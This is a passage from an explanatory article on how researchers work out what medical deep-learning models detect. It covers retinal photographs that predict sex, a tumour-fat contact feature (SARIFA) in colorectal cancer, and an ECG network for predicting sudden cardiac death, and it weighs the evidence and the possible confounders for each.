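Lang and colleagues found a different feature using StylEx, a tool that alters one attribute of an image at a time. Making the vessels of the choroid more visible raised the predicted chance that a patient was male. These vessels show through the retina more clearly in some people than in others.

The expert panel had expected the opposite, based on earlier research. But most of the studies they cite measured the thickness of the choroid, not how visible its vessels are in a photograph, so they contradict the finding only indirectly. The panel suspected that the men and women in UK Biobank differed in short-sightedness or retinal pigmentation. Short-sighted eyes are usually longer, which stretches and thins the layers in front of the choroid and makes its vessels easier to see. Lighter pigment has the same effect. The paper's discussion links more pigmentation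 to a higher predicted chance of female sex, which could reflect the same attribute, since more pigment makes the vessels less visible.

The study did not measure choroidal visibility in new photographs. A first test would compare it between men and women with the same degree of short-sightedness and similar pigmentation. If the difference disappeared, the original difference would reflect the particular people in UK Biobank rather than sex.

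The generator might also have mixed a property of the eye with a property of the photograph. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, criticise GANs for entangling patients' attributes with the camera, image quality and lighting. They instead use a diffusion model, with a classifier to steer the image towards the target class and a penalty to keep it close to the original. In a blinded test, experts could not tell the resulting retinal photographs from real ones.

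They applied the method to diabetic retinopathy, not sex, so it does not yet offer a rival explanation. If used with a sex classifier, the method could show whether a second generator also makes the choroid more visible. However, the images are only 224 pixels wide, which may be too coarse to show small vessels.

### Where the proposals agree

In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) started from clinical measurements instead of a network. Their regression on 42 measurements from 1,653 healthy eyes on the Japanese island of Kumejima separated the sexes with an AUC of 0.80. (The paper calls this an accuracy of 80.4%, but its methods section says the team measured accuracy by AUC.) In this study and two earlier ones, women's optic discs were more oval, their vessels were closer to the fovea, and the colour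 around the disc was greener.

The colour result may match two of the other proposals. Delavari's team converted photographs to greyscale with a formula that gives green more weight than red and blue combined, so a greener ring around a woman's disc would tend to look brighter in greyscale than a man's. A visible choroid also makes the retina look redder, so Lang's attribute could describe the same difference. Researchers in Canada, Japan and the United States may therefore have found the same colour difference around the disc with different tools. That makes it the most promising candidate, although nobody has measured all three versions in the same eyes.

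In the 2025 study of diabetic retinopathy, the maps highlighted the macula in women, and the disc and outer vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetes may damage different parts of the retina in each sex, with women more prone to swelling of the macula and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels, but they did not test this. Their 2023 paper cites a study that found the same split using a different kind of network, with most of the evidence coming from the disc for men and the macula for women, so the pattern may have little to do with diabetes.

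| Proposal | Came from | Tested on new photographs? |
|---|---|---|
| The fovea matters | Errors in diseased eyes (Korot and colleagues) | No |
| More vessel nodes and branches in men | Altered photographs (Delavari and colleagues, 2023) | Yes, passed |
| Darker ring around the disc in men | Same | Yes, passed |
| Longer vessels in men, and more in the upper outer quarter | Same | Yes, passed narrowly |
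| Larger disc in men | Same | Yes, failed |
| More visible choroid in men | StylEx (Lang and colleagues) | No |
| More oval disc, vessels nearer the fovea and greener colour in women | Clinical measurements (Yamashita and colleagues) | Found in three age groups, with a new regression each time |
| Diabetes affects different regions in each sex | Attribution maps (Delavari and colleagues, 2025) | No |

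Passing the test shows that the men's and women's retinas in the photographs differ, but not why. Yamashita and colleagues tried to connect their measurements with female hormones, which are thought to protect against high blood pressure and diabetes. They found more feminine retinas in women who had these conditions, the opposite of what they expected. They then split the women at age 50 and found the association only in the older group. They suggested that high hormone levels had protected these women until menopause. This explanation fits the result, but they arrived at it after seeing the data, and only sex remained significant in a regression that included the other factors. To test the idea, researchers could measure hormones in younger women and follow them through menopause.

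### Several true answers, or one common cause

Even if all the surviving features are real, they could leave most of the signal unexplained. By the bell-curve formula, an AUC of 0.97 requires a combined difference of 2.66 standard deviations. Reaching that would take about 79 independent features as strong as the number of nodes, because $(2.66/0.3)^2 \approx 79$. A network as good as Poplin's must therefore combine many weak signs or use some stronger ones that Delavari's study did not find. An AUC of 0.73, the best that Delavari's network achieved in 2023, takes only about eight such features, so the features a weak network has learned may be a poor guide to those a strong network uses.

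Some of the signal may also be in the retina's depth, which a photograph records only indirectly. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes networks by Munk and colleagues that predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina.

On the other hand, several features could share one cause, and eye length is a plausible one. In *Association between ocular axial length and anthropometrics of Asian adults*, which covered 40 people, men's eyes averaged 25.77 millimetres and women's 25.16, a difference of 2.4%. A camera with a fixed angle of view would therefore capture about 2.4% more retina in each direction in men, or about 5% more area. If the vessels are equally dense, men's photographs will contain about 5% more nodes on average. Because each vessel looks slightly smaller, total vessel length in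 pixels will be only 2.4% greater, and the share of the photograph covered by vessels will be the same.

Delavari's 400 verification photographs fit this well. Men had 5.0% more nodes and 2.1% more vessel length, and vessels covered the same share of the photograph in both sexes. The close match is partly luck, since both studies have wide margins of error. Still, longer eyes could produce these results even if men's and women's vessels branch in the same way. The team adjusted the disc's area for differences in magnification, but apparently not the vessel counts or lengths.

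Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, add evidence from the Kumejima eyes that eye length explains some of the difference between men's and women's retinas. Within each sex, people with more masculine retinas had longer eyes. But eye length can't explain the whole difference. Vessels lie closer to the fovea in longer eyes, and men's eyes are longer on average, yet the vessels lie closer to the fovea in women.

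The Kumejima data could help settle the matter because they include eye length as well as retinal photographs. Researchers could run a strong network on the photographs and measure how much of its accuracy each named feature recovers. They could then compare men and women whose eyes are equally long. Features that no longer differ between the sexes would be consequences of eye length, and the rest would need another explanation.

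## A case from pathology: tumour cells beside fat in colorectal cancer

After surgeons remove a colorectal tumour, doctors must decide whether the patient also needs chemotherapy. Chemotherapy is standard in stage III, when the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. In stage II it has not, and only a small subset of patients benefit from chemotherapy. Current signs do not identify these patients reliably, so a new sign of high risk would be useful. One candidate came from a model trained to predict survival. Pathologists have since scored it in new patients, and another group found nearly the same sign using only a microscope.

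### Learning from survival times

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a model to predict death from colorectal cancer. They used slides from the Medical University of Graz in Austria. They developed the model on 3,652 cases and validated it on two other groups, one of 1,239 cases from 1984 to 2007 and one of 738 cases from 2008 to 2013.

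One network found the tumour on each slide, and another scored patches of it, each about half a millimetre wide. Nobody marked which patches mattered. The only labels were the times at which patients died of the disease or were last known to be alive. Training maximised a quantity called the Cox partial likelihood:

$$\prod_{i\,:\,\text{died}} \frac{e^{f(X_i)}}{\sum_{j\,:\,T_j \ge T_i} e^{f(X_j)}}$$

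Here $X_i$ is patient $i$'s slides, $f(X_i)$ is the risk score and $T_i$ is the time of death or last contact. Each fraction is the model's probability that the person who died at time $T_i$ was patient $i$ rather than someone else still under observation.

Suppose patient A dies after one year, B dies after three, and C is alive when last seen after five. If all three have the same score, the fractions are 1/3 and 1/2, and their product is 0.17. If $e^f$ is instead 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, the fractions are 4/7 and 2/3, and the product rises to 0.38. C has no fraction but appears in both denominators, so survivors also contribute to the network's training.

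The model predicted death from the disease within five years with an AUC of 0.698 in the earlier group and 0.686 in the later one. Nine known features, including age, tumour grade and spread to lymph nodes, did about as well, with AUCs of 0.678 and 0.683. Combining them with the model's score raised the AUCs to 0.733 and 0.721, so the score contained information that the known features lacked.

### Sorting the tissue into clusters

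Wulczyn and Liu (2023) report in *Learning from deep learning* that common interpretability techniques "did not provide clear insights" into the model. Their team instead sorted the tissue by appearance and checked which kinds the model scored as risky.

The team used another network, trained to detect whether ordinary photographs look alike, to turn each patch into a list of numbers. The k-means algorithm then grouped 100,000 patches from the training set. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each patch to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The team tried between 10 and 500 clusters and chose 200, which best fitted the risk scores on separate tuning data. Apart from that choice, the scores did not affect how the patches were grouped.

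For each case in the validation groups, software calculated the share $p_k$ of patches that fell into cluster $k$. The team then fitted a regression of the risk score $S$ on these shares, and measured how much of the variation in scores it explained:

$$S = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\, p_k + \text{error}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the error}}{\text{variance of } S}$$

| Features in the regression | Variation explained, earlier group | Variation explained, later group |
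|---|---|---|
| Known features | 18% | 18% |
| Ten selected clusters | 57% | 61% |
| All 200 clusters | 73% | 80% |

With 200 features and 738 cases, random features would explain about 27% of the variation (200/737). The team corrected its figures so that the expected value for random features is zero, so the clusters' advantage is not due only to the number of features.

The design of the network helps to explain why the method worked so well. The network averages its descriptions of the patches before a final linear step, so a case's score is the average of the scores its patches would get individually:

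$$S = \sum_k p_k\, \bar{s}_k,$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the average score of that case's patches in cluster $k$. If patches in the same cluster get similar scores in every case, the shares alone nearly determine $S$. A model that responded to the arrangement of tissue across a whole slide would be harder to explain in this way.

These percentages come from a regression on clusters that software measured. Pathologists described the ten selected clusters, but the regression did not use their descriptions, so it can't show how much of the score someone could reproduce from a written definition.

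### The feature with the highest score

In the most typical patches of one cluster that stood out, pathologists saw small groups of poorly or moderately differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost much of their resemblance to normal tissue) next to substantial fat. The team named this the tumour-adipose feature. For comparison, they also had pathologists outline known signs, then calculated the model's average score for each.

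| Tissue in the patch | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| Tumour-adipose feature | 2.76 |
| Cancer in lymph or blood vessels (known sign) | 1.03 |
| Cluster with the next-highest score: tumour in abundant fibrous tissue | 0.97 |
| Cancer along nerves (known sign) | 0.75 |
| Small groups of cells breaking away inside the tumour (known sign) | 0.33 |
| Out-of-focus patches, mostly low-grade tumour | −0.86 |
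| Low-grade tumour that still forms tubes | −0.87 |

The out-of-focus cluster was among the ten selected, so the method also picks up flaws in the scans.

The share of a case's patches in the fat cluster predicted death almost as well as the full model:

| AUC for death within five years | Model, earlier group | Feature, earlier group | Model, later group | Feature, later group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
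| Stage II | 0.680 | 0.645 | 0.663 | 0.634 |
| Stage III | 0.655 | 0.629 | 0.655 | 0.682 |
| Both stages | 0.698 | 0.661 | 0.686 | 0.682 |

With both stages combined, the feature achieved 81% of the model's improvement over guessing in the earlier group and 98% in the later one. The 98% is probably partly due to luck, because it depends on stage III cases, where the feature did better than the model it came from but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

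The team ran these analyses after applying the model to both validation groups, and described them as exploratory. They chose the feature mainly for its risk scores, not its link to deaths, so that link is less likely to be due to chance. But neither group could then serve as held-back data for testing the feature.

Depth of invasion was an obvious rival explanation. Most of the fat near a bowel tumour lies outside the muscle of the bowel wall, so a tumour usually has to grow through the muscle to reach it. Pathologists already record depth as a T category, from T1 to T4, so a feature that only indicated deep tumours would add nothing to their reports. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within T3, the category for tumours that have grown through the muscle but not through the bowel's outer surface. Both the model's score and the feature were still significantly associated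 with survival.

This rules out the T category as the whole explanation, but the depth of invasion could still be. T3 includes both tumours that have barely entered the fat and tumours that have grown far into it. *Integrating artificial intelligence (AI) into colorectal cancer reporting* (Bräutigam, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that dividing T3 by depth is useful. A stricter test would measure the depth in millimetres and compare patients with equally deep tumours.

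The team also tested whether people could recognise the feature. Two pathologists and three other team members studied 50 example patches, practised on 50 more with feedback, and then judged 200 new ones, half of them from the fat cluster. The pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the others 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

The feature is therefore easy to learn, but the test was easier than clinical work, so scoring whole cases needed a separate study. The comparison patches were a random sample of other tumour tissue, and probably few of them were hard to tell apart from the feature. The feature is also much rarer on real slides than in the test. If it occurs in 2 of every 100 patches, a reader who is right 93% of the time, whether or not the feature is present, will flag about nine patches, and only two of them will contain it.

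### Pathologists score whole cases

In March 2023, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues published *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, a test of the feature in 258 patients treated for stage II or III colon cancer in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists learned the feature from the earlier examples and practised on archived cases. They then examined every tumour slide under an ordinary microscope, independently and without knowing the patients' outcomes. They graded the feature as absent, unifocal, multifocal or widespread, and settled disagreements together afterwards.

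They gave the same grade in 72% of cases. When they judged only whether the feature was widespread, they agreed in 90% of cases, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for cancer in lymph or blood vessels, a feature pathologists have reported for years.

The table compares each grade with absence of the feature, after adjustment for stage. The hazard ratios are for death from any cause.

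| Grade | Patients | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unifocal | 26 | 0.91 | 0.46–1.78 |
| Multifocal | 31 | 1.00 | 0.55–1.84 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 1.23–2.85 |

Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). Adjusting for age, sex, grade, tumour location and other known features lowered the hazard ratio only slightly, to 1.79.

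The main analysis, planned in advance, counted the feature as present only if it was multifocal or widespread. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.55 (1.07 to 2.25). For death from the cancer it was 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62), which was not significant, with only 36 such deaths. The abstract describes this analysis as comparing presence with absence, although it counted the 26 unifocal cases as absent.

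The team calls the association "quantity-dependent", but the data look more like a threshold effect, since the two lower grades carried no measurable extra risk. Those grades had so few patients, though, that the study could have missed a moderate effect. A pilot on 200 cases prompted the analysis by amount, and the team does not say in the main text whether any of those patients were among the 258.

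Even so, this is the most important test in this case, because the pathologists worked without the model, in another country, and the feature still predicted survival beyond the known features. The result calls for some caution because only two pathologists at one hospital took part, and several of the researchers had helped discover the feature.

### A sign that people had found independently

While the Graz team was studying its model, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, were looking at places where tumour cells touch fat. They named these areas SARIFA, for "stroma areactive invasion front areas". At the edge of most tumours, the body lays down fibrous tissue or sends in immune cells. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, at its advancing edge, at least one tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells lies directly against fat cells, with no such reaction in between.

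Five months after the Graz paper appeared, Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021) described the sign in colon cancer in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*. Bräutigam and colleagues write that the model's feature "was then translated into" SARIFA. But Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), whose team included people from both groups, say in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* that the two arose independently.

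They went back to the patches that the Graz team had published and checked each one for direct contact.

| Patches | With direct contact |
|---|---|
| Fat cluster, most typical | 25 of 25 |
| Fat cluster, random sample | 16 of 25 |
| Fat cluster, practice set | 13 of 25 |
| Fat cluster, recognition test | 63 of 100 |
| Fat cluster, total | 117 of 175 (67%) |
| Other clusters | 0 of 125 |

The overlap is large, though the total includes 25 patches chosen for being typical. In the patches without contact, a strip of fibrous tissue or inflammation often separated the tumour from the fat, or only mucus touched the fat. A few contained immune cells or nerve tissue that looked like cancer.

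The sample shows that contact is uncommon outside the fat cluster, but it can't show that most contact falls within it. The result for the other clusters, zero out of 125, is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.4%. The average cluster holds 0.5% of all patches, so if the fat cluster is about that size, 10,000 patches would include 50 from it, about 32 of them with contact. The other 9,950 could include as many as 239 with contact.

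The comparison also showed that the Graz team's description of the feature, tumour cells "adjacent to" fat, is imprecise. It also fits cells that are merely nearby, but in every one of the most typical patches the tumour cells touched the fat. Contact may be what matters, and the description doesn't require it.

### Does the tumour have to touch the fat?

Tumours that are near fat but not touching it should be more dangerous than others if closeness is enough, but not if contact is necessary. Alternatively, only the amount of fat may matter. *Deep Learning Analysis of the Adipose Tissue and the Prediction of Prognosis* (Lin, Qi and colleagues, 2022) linked a high proportion of fat on slides to poor outcomes, using a measure that did not involve contact.

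To separate the effect of tumour cells being close to fat from that of touching it, Reitsam and colleagues used 207 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection. An earlier study, *Novel biomarker SARIFA in colorectal cancer*, had classified 69 of them as SARIFA-positive and 138 as negative. Among the 138, 45 had tumours with the tumour-adipose feature but no contact. Survival was not significantly shorter in these 45 patients than in the other 93, although overall survival tended to be shorter (p = 0.22). The team took this as a sign that direct contact may drive most of the difference in survival.

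That is a sharper hypothesis than the original, and easier to score, because readers don't have to decide how close is close. But the result is weak evidence for it. The number of deaths a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio $HR$ at the 5% level is roughly

$$d = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{q(1-q)\,(\ln HR)^2},$$

where $q$ is the share of patients with the feature, here 45/138, or about 0.33. For the hazard ratio of 1.55 from Monza, $d$ is about 186, which is more than the number of patients in the group. For 1.87 it is about 91, or two thirds of them, and half of the TCGA patients had been followed for less than about 2.2 years. The study would probably have missed an effect as large as the one in Monza even if closeness alone had produced it.

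A significant result for contact and a non-significant one for closeness also don't show that the two differ. A direct test would compare survival between the 69 patients whose tumours touched fat and the 45 whose tumours were only near it. Ideally, the test would use a much larger group and compare equally deep tumours.

One small area of contact is enough to make a tumour SARIFA-positive, but in Monza only the widespread feature carried extra risk. Many of the unifocal cases may have lacked contact, or small amounts of contact may matter less than the SARIFA rule implies. Scoring both contact and extent on the same slides would help to distinguish these explanations.

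### What the genes add

Reitsam and colleagues also compared gene activity in 196 of the tumours. Two genes that help cells take up and carry fatty acids, *FABP4* and *CD36*, were about 4.6 and 3.8 times as active in tumours with the tumour-adipose feature as in tumours without it. High activity of either gene was also associated with worse survival on most measures.

The team counted every SARIFA-positive tumour as having the tumour-adipose feature, so much of this difference could come from the tumours that touched fat. Tumours that were near fat without touching it had intermediate levels of both genes, but the differences between neighbouring groups were not significant. In a search across all genes, 60, including several involved in fat metabolism, were more active in tumours that touched fat than in those that were only near it.

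The findings fit the idea that cancer cells feed on neighbouring fat, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that samples with contact contained more fat. The measurements came from whole pieces of tissue, not separate cells, and one of the 60 genes, *ADIPOQ*, codes for a hormone that fat cells make. Earlier work by the Augsburg group also found more of the *FABP4* and *CD36* proteins in SARIFA-positive tumours. Measuring gene activity cell by cell, at the border and elsewhere in the same tumour, would be a better test, and Reitsam and colleagues call for such work.

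### Does the model respond to contact?

Tumour near fat is also associated with high risk scores from other outcome-trained models. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined a separately trained survival model in four cohorts with more than 4,000 patients. In 349 patients from outside the model's training data, the odds of a high-risk score were 8.4 times as high if the tumour was SARIFA-positive, after adjustment for T category and lymph nodes. These three features together explained only 29.6% of the variation in scores, so most of what the model uses has not been identified.

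The Graz group also applied its clustering method to the spread of cancer to lymph nodes, in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*. It found a similar cluster of mostly fat and inflammatory cells, with occasional tumour cells. Only 11 of the cluster's 35 published patches showed tumour cells in direct contact with fat, which suggests that inflamed fat may be informative on its own.

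None of this shows that the original model detects contact. It worked at low magnification, with each pixel covering 2 micrometres, so a strip of fibrous tissue 4 micrometres wide would be two pixels across. The model may respond to tumour and fat in the same patch, whether or not they touch. Researchers could test this by editing images to add a thin strip of fibrous tissue between tumour and fat, adding an equal strip elsewhere as a control, and comparing the scores. If the score hardly changes, contact could still be the better predictor of patients' outcomes, even though the model never used it.

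### Evidence from outside cohorts

By 2026, studies of SARIFA had included far more patients than studies of the tumour-adipose feature. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined results that the original studies had adjusted for known features.

| Outcome | Cohorts | Patients | Hazard ratio with contact | 95% confidence interval |
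|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from the cancer | 7 | 5,932 | 1.77 | 1.55–2.01 |
| Death from any cause | 5 | 4,545 | 1.53 | 1.39–1.68 |

The results varied little between cohorts, and kappa between readers ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. Contact is rare in T1 and T2 tumours, so tumour depth again has to be ruled out as the explanation. *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers* included only deep tumours, and contact still predicted a worse outcome. In two Finnish cohorts, when contact and tumour budding (small groups of cells breaking away from the tumour) were analysed together, only contact remained associated with death from the cancer.

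All the studies were retrospective, and researchers who had developed the sign wrote several of them, as well as the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis also contains small errors. It lists 22.0% of tumours in a large Dutch series as positive, but the original paper, *The relationship between Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), Warburg-subtype and survival*, gives 28.7%.

A separate group in China found a similar figure, a hazard ratio of 1.48 for death from any cause in colorectal cancer (Lao, Tian and Guan, 2026, *The Association of SARIFA with Poor Prognosis and Aggressive Tumor Phenotypes*). Their result is a useful check on the calculation but not independent evidence, because they drew on many of the same studies. They rated the evidence on survival across all the cancers they covered as moderately certain.

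These cohorts tested the sign that people had found. The evidence on survival for the model's own feature, as scored by pathologists, still comes mainly from the 258 patients in Monza.

### Fuel for the tumour or a mark of aggression

Contact with fat could make a tumour more dangerous, or already dangerous tumours could be more likely to reach fat. Laboratory work offers some support for the first idea. When researchers grow colorectal cancer cells next to fat cells, the fat cells release fatty acids and the cancer cells take them up through proteins such as CD36, according to the review *Lipid metabolic reprogramming in colorectal cancer*. These experiments don't show that this uptake shortens patients' lives.

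Other findings fit the second idea at least as well. SARIFA-positive tumours have more of the enzymes that break down surrounding tissue, which could explain why no barrier separates them from the fat. In the Finnish cohorts, these tumours also contained fewer T cells, which help to fight tumours. Reitsam and colleagues acknowledge that the weak immune response could come before the contact with fat or result from it.

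*Distinct NK cell dynamics in SARIFA positive colorectal cancer patients* (2026) examined natural killer cells, another part of the immune system. Its title describes the differences between SARIFA-positive patients and the others as "patient-intrinsic" and persistent after surgery. If so, contact between tumour cells and fat can't be the only cause. But only 12 of the 40 patients were SARIFA-positive, and 75% of those were women, compared with 25% of the others, so sex could account for some of the differences.

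If fat feeds the tumour, blocking CD36 or *FABP4* in animals should slow tumours that touch fat more than tumours that don't. There should be no such difference if contact with fat is only a mark of aggression.

### Use in treatment and reporting

Doctors would have more reason to look for contact if it predicted who benefits from treatment. In the Dutch series, chemotherapy or other treatment after surgery was associated with longer survival in SARIFA-positive patients, but less so or not at all in the others. Lao and colleagues suggest that SARIFA may therefore predict response. However, Reitsam and colleagues point out that a direct test found no significant difference in benefit between the groups. They also say the Dutch result supports predictions from gene activity, but those predictions suggested that SARIFA-positive tumours resist oxaliplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, which would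 mean less benefit rather than more.

Routine reports do not yet have to include either sign. The World Health Organization's classification lists budding, grade and tumour subtype as essential, and Bräutigam and colleagues include contact between tumour and fat among the features that standard reports leave out. Their proposal for a future report also omits it. They say novel features have not been compared with conventional ones in the same analysis, overlooking the Finnish comparison with budding. But they are right to ask for prospective trials, in which pathologists would score contact at diagnosis and doctors would follow the patients from then on.

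## A case from cardiology: an ECG sign of sudden cardiac death

Sudden cardiac death usually begins with an arrhythmia, a fault in the heart's rhythm that stops it pumping blood. An implanted defibrillator can detect the fault and end it with a shock, but doctors struggle to identify who needs one. They rely mainly on the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), an ultrasound measure of the share of blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Most people who die suddenly never had their LVEF measured, and only a minority of those who did had a low value. Two thirds of the defibrillators implanted because of a low LVEF never deliver a life-saving shock.

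An ECG is cheaper than an ultrasound scan, and researchers had already tried to predict these deaths from it. Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues (2024), in *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk*, trained a network on 1,827 ECGs from people in the Portland area of Oregon who later died suddenly, and on ECGs from a control group. Because the cases and controls were selected separately, the study can't show how many of the people the network flags in a whole population will die. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, instead used every ECG from a Swedish region, and then tried to find out what their network had detected.

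### Leads, the QRS complex and the axis

An ECG measures voltages between electrodes on the skin. A standard recording has twelve leads, which show the same heartbeats from different directions. Leads I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF come from electrodes on the arms and legs, and V1 to V6 come from electrodes across the chest. Lead aVL shows the heart from the left shoulder. A lead's line rises when the electrical wave that makes the heart contract travels towards that lead's viewpoint and falls when the wave travels away.

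The QRS complex is the tall, narrow spike that appears as the wave crosses the ventricles, the heart's two pumping chambers. Its upward peak is the R wave, and a dip just after the peak is the S wave.

The axis is the wave's average direction, seen from the front. In left axis deviation, it points further up and to the patient's left than normal. A common cause is left anterior fascicular block, a failure in one of the thin bundles of fibres that carry the signal into the left ventricle.

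### Learning from death certificates

The data were 441,614 ECGs recorded in Region Halland between 2010 and 2016. The network learned to predict whether the patient would die of sudden cardiac death within a year. A death counted as sudden cardiac death if the death certificate gave a cardiac or ill-defined cause and the person died outside hospital or within 24 hours of admission. The network also learned to tell sudden cardiac deaths from other deaths and to predict a low LVEF.

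Before any analysis, the team set aside a random 40% of patients in a "lockbox". They developed the network on half of the remaining data and tested it on the other half, and the journal's referees judged those results. The team planned to wait for provisional acceptance, then retrain the network in the same way on all 60%, freeze it and run it once on the lockbox, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper. They told the editor they would understand if the new results changed the decision. Sendhil Mullainathan, an author of both papers, had used a similar safeguard in the mug-shot study.

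There are therefore two sets of results, from two networks and two groups of patients:

| | Version the referees saw | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| ECGs used for training | 117,039 | 262,554 |
| Swedish ECGs used for testing | 89,414 | 113,072 (lockbox) |
| AUC, sudden cardiac death, Sweden | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| High-risk group, share of ECGs | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Sudden cardiac deaths within a year, high-risk group | 6.1% | 7.0% |
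| Sudden cardiac deaths within a year, low LVEF | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| AUC, dangerous arrhythmias, Sweden | 0.743 | 0.717 |
| AUC, dangerous arrhythmias, United States | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| AUC, arrhythmic cardiac arrests, Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |
| AUC, other cardiac arrests, Taiwan | 0.585 | 0.582 |
| US ECGs above the Swedish risk threshold | 22.6% | 3.4% |

The main result was better on data the team had never used, which is strong evidence against overfitting. The larger training set probably explains the improvement. The last row is less reassuring because the average predicted risk for American patients fell from 2.9% to 0.64% between the two versions, although the network ranked those patients about as well as before. Hospitals in another country could therefore use the ranking, but they would have to check the predicted risks against their own patients' outcomes before adopting a threshold.

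### The high-risk group

Obermeyer and colleagues took their threshold from randomised trials of defibrillators, whose control groups had a median sudden cardiac death rate of 4.9% a year. They chose the largest group of ECGs whose rate was reliably at least that high. That group made up 2.2% of the lockbox ECGs and had a rate of 7.0% (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 9.5%). The interval's lower limit equals the trial median by design. The team chose this rule earlier but needed the lockbox deaths to apply it, so the size of the group was not fixed in advance.

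The high-risk group makes up 2.2% of ECGs. News reports, including the one in Scientific American, describe it as 2.2% of patients, but many patients had several ECGs. The lockbox contained 711 ECGs from the year before a sudden cardiac death, and the high-risk group included about a quarter of them. The interval is so wide because those 711 ECGs came from only 143 people. All the figures are for patients under 80, who account for only about a quarter of sudden cardiac deaths in the region's data.

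Most of the high-risk ECGs (86.1%) came from people who were not known to have a low LVEF. Many had never had it measured, as an LVEF was available for only 22.5% of the ECGs. But the network also found high-risk patients among those with a normal LVEF, and 6.4% of these patients died suddenly within a year. The two markers work better together than either does alone, since the rate was 10.7% when the ECG was high-risk and the LVEF was low, compared with 3.4% when only the LVEF was low.

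For comparison, a standard calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk reached an AUC of 0.697 on the same outcome, and an earlier ECG network trained to predict heart disease reached 0.655.

### Checking that the deaths were arrhythmic

A death certificate can record a death from stroke or lung failure as a sudden cardiac death. A network trained on such labels might learn to find people who are about to die of any cause, and a defibrillator would not help most of them.

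The team ran the Swedish network, unchanged, on 251,858 ECGs from a health system in San Diego. The American data had no causes of death, so the team checked the predictions against records of ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia, the arrhythmias that a defibrillator can stop. Among the 2.2% with the highest predicted risk, 29.1% had one of these arrhythmias recorded within a year, compared with 3.8% overall. The network predicted these arrhythmias better in San Diego than in Sweden. At the same predicted risk, American patients were six times as likely to have one recorded, probably because American hospitals are paid more when they document it.

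The Taiwanese dataset was much smaller but more detailed. Staff at a hospital in Taipei had investigated 257 cardiac arrests individually and attributed 96 to an arrhythmia. Using ECGs from before the arrest, the network separated these 96 patients from 4,011 other emergency patients with an AUC of 0.767. For arrests with other causes, such as lung or brain disease, the AUC was only 0.582. This comparison is a good test because the two figures should have been similar if the network simply detected people close to death.

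Still, the high-risk patients in Sweden were very ill. The team's regression, adjusted for age and sex, implies that about 36% of those without a defibrillator died of any cause within a year, compared with 5% of low-risk patients. Fewer than one in five of those deaths were sudden cardiac deaths. These figures don't contradict the Taiwanese result, because heart failure and many other diseases kill people without a sudden arrest. But they don't fit HCPLive's headline, *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026), or the article's description of the patients as "otherwise healthy".

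The deaths from other causes also complicate the evidence that defibrillators would help. High-risk patients who already had a defibrillator died suddenly 54% less often than the regression predicted, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. Their rate of death from any cause was 12.6 points lower than predicted. Defibrillators prevent only arrhythmic deaths, so unless the death certificates missed a great many of those, something else must account for most of the 12.6 points. The most likely explanation is that doctors seldom implant a defibrillator in someone they expect to die soon of something else. Obermeyer and colleagues warn about this kind of confounding and call a randomised trial crucial.

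### Morphing a heartbeat

Attribution maps had shown only which parts of the ECG influenced the network's prediction, so the team generated counterfactual heartbeats, much as the mug-shot study had morphed faces.

Their generator, a variational autoencoder, represented a single heartbeat, recorded in all twelve leads, as 512 numbers. Let $z_k$ be the numbers after $k$ steps, $G$ the decoder that turns them into a heartbeat, and $S$ the network that scores its risk. Each step moves the numbers a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that raises the score fastest:

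$$z_{k+1} = z_k + \eta\,\nabla_z S\big(G(z_k)\big)$$

The team started from 56 randomly chosen beats. They repeated the step on each beat until its predicted risk reached the 90th percentile, up to a maximum of 2,000 times. Each resulting series of beats begins with a real patient's low-risk ECG and gradually turns into a high-risk version of it.

Most of the changes were familiar. The axis rotated to the left, as it does in left anterior fascicular block, and the R wave grew less than normal from one chest lead to the next. Cardiologists already associate both changes with poor blood supply to the heart, which makes them useful positive controls.

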